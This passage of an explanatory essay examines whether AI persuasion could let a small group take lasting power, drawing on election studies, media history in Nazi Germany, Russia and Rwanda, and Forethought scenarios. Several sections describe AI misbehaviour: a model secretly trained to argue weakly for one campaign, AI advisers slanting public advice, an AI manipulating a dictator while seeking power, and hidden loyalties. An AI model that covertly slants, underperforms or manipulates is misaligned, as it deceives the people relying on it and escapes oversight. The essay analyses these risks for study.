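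Unlike participants in a 14-minute debate, people using assistants mostly want help with something other than politics, and an assistant that kept steering them towards it would annoy them. Subtle slanting would be harder to notice but might also persuade less. If people did discover it, Mercier's theory implies that they would stop listening to the assistant once they thought it had a motive to mislead them. The danger is greatest where people can't easily switch to a competitor. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to make little difference to public opinion at scale, but they warn that states which control AI development may build their preferred narratives into it.

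Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see, already have enormous reach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system trained to maximise clicks can succeed either by learning what people like or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He suggested that the second method may push users towards more extreme political views, although nobody designed the system to do so.

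The argument shows what such a system has an incentive to do, but the evidence that this happens is weaker. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. This is evidence against a strong short-term effect, but it doesn't rule out a slow one. It also doesn't rule out an effect that changes a whole society at once, because the people the users knew still had the usual feed. The study also didn't test a feed deliberately built to favour one side.

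A group could also use AI to run thousands of fake accounts cheaply and have them join conversations that people are already having. Nyhan and colleagues expect AI to help less capable groups produce content that they previously lacked the staff to make. But cheap content does not create more attention, and the fake accounts may end up talking mostly to each other.

Fake accounts could be more useful for feigning consensus than for winning arguments. A false consensus would matter little in a secret ballot, but it could keep protesters at home or help a military coup that depends on shared expectations.

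### What happened in real elections

In 2024, nearly half the world's population could vote, and many commentators predicted that AI would cause chaos. *AI Deepfakes in Elections Not Yet a Problem* (Guriev, 2024) concluded that the worst predictions had not come true. Simon and Altay agree, and argue that traditional influences, including politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, mattered much more than AI.

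In an opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries less about AI persuasion than about elected leaders who ignore the law with the support of business and media elites. Such leaders don't need a superhuman persuader, though one could still help them keep that support.

AI companies have also looked among their own users for influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to sway opinion. In May 2024, OpenAI described five such operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It said none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its tools. But a company can report only the operations it catches, and it can't monitor people who run freely available models on their own computers.

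Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer thought domestic or foreign groups might use AI agents to flood social media and deepen political divisions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* Researchers usually need many months to find out whether such a campaign changed votes, so those elections can't yet settle the question.

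People who take the threat more seriously can fairly reply that AI was weaker in 2024 and that few campaigns used it in the way they fear. Models available in late 2024 and early 2025 were only as persuasive as campaign videos, while those that Chen and colleagues tested later in 2025 were more persuasive. A quiet election is also weak evidence about a group with exclusive access, because no such group took part.

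But the reply answers only part of the sceptical case. Simon and Altay's main reasons are that attention is scarce and that people's political loyalties are hard to shift, and neither depends on how good AI was in 2024. Better models could make loyalties easier to shift by making stronger arguments. They would do less to overcome the scarcity of attention unless people came to rely on them for news and advice. In that case, much would depend on who controlled the models and how easily people could turn to another source.

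## Turning influence into lasting control

An AI that swings one close election gives its owner a few years in office. During that time, courts can block the winner, rivals can copy the winner's methods and officials can refuse orders. Voters can then choose someone else at the next election. The win can become lasting dominance only if these checks stop working. That could happen if opponents lose the means to respond, or if the ruler no longer needs anyone's consent.

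In Germany, the Nazi vote fell from 37.3% in July 1932 to 33.1% in November. Hitler still became chancellor nearly three months later, because conservative politicians made a deal that they wrongly thought would constrain him. His party then won 43.9% in March 1933, still short of a majority. By that summer his government had outlawed every other party, closed the independent newspapers and abolished the trade unions, so his hold on power now depended little on how many Germans he had persuaded.

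### When only one side can speak

Economists have tried to measure how much control of the media contributed to episodes like this. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used two abrupt changes in what German radio broadcast. Radio avoided politics until 1929, when the government introduced news that favoured its own side and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. In January 1933 the Nazis took control of the stations. The researchers predicted each town's signal strength from the location and power of the transmitters, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with and without reception.

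"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that without radio, which the Weimar government then controlled, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. After the Nazis took control of radio, five weeks of their broadcasts raised their vote in the March 1933 election from an estimated 41.0% to 43.9%. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of what the party had gained since the November 1932 election.

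The estimate for Russia is larger. In the 1999 parliamentary election, about three-quarters of the population could receive the only national television channel independent of the government. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) found that access to the channel cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3. The state-controlled company Gazprom took over the channel in 2001.

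These effects are very large compared with those of American campaigns, which moved the vote by about 0.13 points when they contacted voters shortly before a general election. Party loyalties were probably weaker in Russia, and people who watch a channel every day spend far more time with it than they would with a canvasser. An American campaign also adds just one more message to the thousands that voters already hear, while viewers of the only independent channel can learn things they would not hear elsewhere. If that helps explain the larger effects, a small group may gain more from silencing the other side than from improving its own arguments.

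Radio may also have moved people to act. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority died, presenters on the station RTLM urged listeners to join the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared villages with better and worse reception, which varied almost at random because hills blocked the signal. Using later prosecutions to measure participation, he estimated that the broadcasts caused about 51,000 people to take part, a tenth of all participants.

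The station drew an estimated 6,000 people into the militias through reception in their own villages and another 16,000 through reception in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person. A persuader may therefore need to reach far fewer people directly than they want to mobilise, provided that those they reach include organisers.

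In an article outlined in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, Gordon Danning disputes the finding. Rwandans often gathered to listen where reception was good, so a village with a signal in a fifth of its area might have had far more than a fifth of its residents listening. Danning also found that leaving reception out of the statistical model barely changed how well it predicted violence.

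Both points are compatible with the broadcasts having had an effect. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make an effect look smaller, and accounting for a cause of one-tenth of the violence might do little to improve predictions for any one area. But the errors may not be random, so the 10% figure is less certain than it looks. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* discusses a separate argument by the political scientist Scott Straus that the messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. Comparing villages caught up in the same war can't test that argument.

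A ruler may not need to silence every other source. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) describes an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, some of whom were given 18 months of free access to software that bypassed internet censorship. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Some students also got four months of encouragement to read foreign news, including newsletters and quizzes with small cash prizes. They kept reading after the prizes stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, they also reported 21.3% less trust in the government. But what they learned spread slowly. When a student knew about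 a censored event, a roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more students got free access, but might not survive if all of them also got the encouragement.

### Did propaganda change minds?

Hugo Mercier thinks people greatly exaggerate the power of propaganda. According to Darwinian Business' *Not Born Yesterday, by Hugo Mercier* (2022), he argues that essentially no persuasion took place in Nazi Germany. In his view, "what matters is the audience's state of mind and material conditions", and once people are ready for extreme actions, somebody will turn up to lead them. strategy+business' *The evolution of trust* reports his view that North Koreans go along with propaganda to stay safe while privately scoffing at it.

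The German evidence supports a weaker version of this. Once the Nazis were in power, people in places with better radio reception sent more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and more Jews were deported from those places, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. Adena and colleagues found that the effect was strongest where antisemitism had a long history, which they measured partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death, six centuries earlier. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts reduced both letters and deportations.

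The backfire is evidence that some listeners responded to the message itself. If the broadcasts had only signalled that nobody would punish attacks on Jews, they should not have reduced hostility anywhere. So Mercier's claim that propaganda had essentially no persuasive effect looks too strong, but he seems right that it worked mainly on people who already leaned towards its message.

Children may be easier to influence than adults. Macau Daily Times describes a study of 5,300 Germans surveyed in 1996 and 2006, in which those who had gone to school under the Nazis were far more likely to hold negative views of Jews than people born earlier or later. A regime that survives long enough to educate a generation may not have to convert many adults. AI tutors could presumably shape children's political views too, though nobody has studied their political influence over close to a whole childhood.

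If AI propaganda also works mainly on people who already half agree, it will be hard to use to impose an unpopular ideology. This matters less to a group that wants only power, because it can choose whichever message people are already inclined to accept.

### Who decides what the AI will argue for

AI could make public debate one-sided if only one side has access to the most persuasive system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by human motivation and skill could instead depend on access to the most powerful AI, so that a campaign with better AI could beat rivals with stronger arguments.

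The other is control by the supplier, which can happen even if everyone has equal access. Suppose two campaigns rent the same model on the same terms, but its supplier has secretly trained it to argue at full strength for one and only as well as an elite debater for the other. In the contest with human experts, the AI at full strength was worth about 12.9 points and an elite debater 8.3. The favoured campaign would then have a lead of 4.6 points per conversation, the same as if it alone had the AI and its rival had hired elite debaters. Checking only who had access would not reveal this.

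AI companies already decide what their models will argue for. GPT-5.2, for example, usually refuses to promote conspiracy theories, which protects people. But a company that can train a model to refuse this can also train it to give weak arguments for an opposition party.

In *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar of Forethought imagines this kind of control. Two AI companies, Apex and Paradox, want to merge, which would give them 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The president proposes to block the merger. A powerful government council, whose AI systems all run on Apex technology, then produces models that predict economic collapse if the president goes ahead. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, which are mostly weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, and get persuasive arguments that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal quietly fails. Having two suppliers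 to choose from makes no difference for the public, because both want the merger.

Competition would be a better safeguard if there were many suppliers with conflicting interests. Their models' answers would contradict one another, and anyone who suspected a slanted answer could check it against another model. Hadshar thinks this could happen if progress comes to depend less on enormous training runs, because more companies could then afford to compete at the frontier and those that fell behind might catch up. Cheap persuasion could also help weaker groups. In an earlier version of their paper, cited in Clark's *Import AI 462*, Hackenburg and colleagues warned that AI could consolidate the influence of people who are already powerful, but also suggested that it could help small charities, grassroots activists and people who represent themselves in court.

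This hope depends on people consulting more than one source, and the Beijing students mostly didn't until someone gave them a reason to. But the students lived under censorship, whereas users in a democracy would hear from friends, journalists and rival companies that an assistant was biased. A small charity with a very persuasive AI would also have to get people's attention.

Narrow groups such as journalists and supreme court judges may be more important targets than the general public. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar said that such groups are probably a more important check on power. She expects events to move so fast that these groups will have to use AI to decide what deserves their attention. An AI supplier seeking to influence them would only need to slant what a few hundred people read.

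### Ruling without consent

Even a ruler with complete control of the media depends on workers who can quit, strike or leak. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI replaced such workers, as Forethought expects it could, strikes and civil disobedience might lose their force. The ruler could also replace the people who helped with the takeover, including close allies, who are often best placed to remove a dictator.

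Researchers at Forethought think such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely, because AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. A dictatorship normally faces a crisis when the dictator dies, but it might avoid one if its army and civil service were machines that all followed the same instructions.

If they are right, a group does not have to keep people persuaded to stay in power. Most of the effect of a conversation with an AI disappears within ten months. That is a serious problem for a ruler who depends on public support, but it matters much less to a group that needs people to go along with it only until the machines are in place.

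Hadshar thinks power could also become concentrated without a coup. She told Qureshi she does not expect a country like the United States to abolish the vote. In her scenario, AI systems built by large technology companies help the parties choose their candidates, and the systems favour candidates who suit those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so elections are decided by who offers the most generous state payments. Voters are getting richer and see little reason to object, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

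Whether this counts as lasting dominance depends on how few people end up in charge. In Hadshar's milder versions, a fairly broad set of organisations holds power, and they could still check one another. In the extreme version, a handful of people make the important decisions, and voters can't remove them because elections no longer affect those decisions.

Hadshar takes seriously the objection that nearly everyone would lose from this, including most people who are powerful today, and so they should unite to prevent it. She adds that AI might make it easier for large numbers of people to coordinate, but she doubts they would notice the problem in time, since the same systems would shape what they knew about it. Hadshar and Forethought also both assume that AI can replace almost all human labour, including physical work. Otherwise, a ruler would have to keep the workers they still needed,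 such as electricians and truck drivers, reasonably content.

### Does AI strengthen autocrats or mislead them?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that dictatorships used to suffer from gathering all their information in one place, because no central office could process it. AI can process it, so he thinks the old weakness may become an advantage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it would probably improve both propaganda and surveillance. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) suggested that much more powerful models could in effect brainwash many people after getting to know them over months or years.

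Nobody has tested that last claim, but there is some evidence on surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. If people in dictatorships obey mainly out of fear, as Mercier's remarks about North Korea suggest, surveillance may do more than persuasion to keep a ruler in power.

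Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make autocrats more ignorant. Frightened citizens hide their opinions and officials falsify reports. An AI trained on the resulting data will repeat the errors, and the ruler may trust its answers more than those of a nervous adviser. Harari points out in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI seeking power in a dictatorship might have to manipulate only one paranoid person, the dictator. A company or an aide who secretly controlled the ruler's AI might also have to manipulate only the ruler.

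Both sides could be right, because a badly informed ruler can still be hard to remove if nobody is able to exploit the ruler's mistakes. Hadshar points out that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with states that were governed differently. Future autocrats might escape this pressure if one state dominated all the others, or if rival rulers used AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world between them. She is not sure that such an agreement is technically possible.

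### Safeguards and their gaps

Fear of AI manipulation in elections is widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey shortly before the 2024 election, 57% of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread false or misleading information about the candidates.

Forethought recommends that developers share their most advanced capabilities with several independent parties and check their models for secret loyalties. It recommends that governments bar their own AI from serving partisan interests, buy military AI from more than one company, and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Sharing capabilities would make exclusive access less likely, but it wouldn't stop a supplier from slanting the model everyone shares. A ban on partisan use would be hard to enforce in borderline cases, since a government chatbot that explains a new policy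 well also helps the party that introduced it. And a leader who is already powerful might remove the rules, as Forethought acknowledges.

Some safeguards also shift power from one group to another. Hadshar gives the example of a company that secretly builds in a way to switch off its AI if the government tries to seize power with it. An audit for secret loyalties would remove that protection. Likewise, government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more opportunity to abuse their position.

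AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe dangers from new models, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 and said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its ban on using its products for political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, meaning AI that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Companies write these policies themselves and can change them, so the policies offer little protection if the small group seeking dominance is a company's own leadership.

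Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It would probably not cover a chatbot that persuades people with dozens of mostly accurate claims.

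The Act puts AI intended to influence how people vote in a separate high-risk category with stricter duties. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In Forethought's executive coup scenario, the leader cites national security as the reason for taking over AI development.
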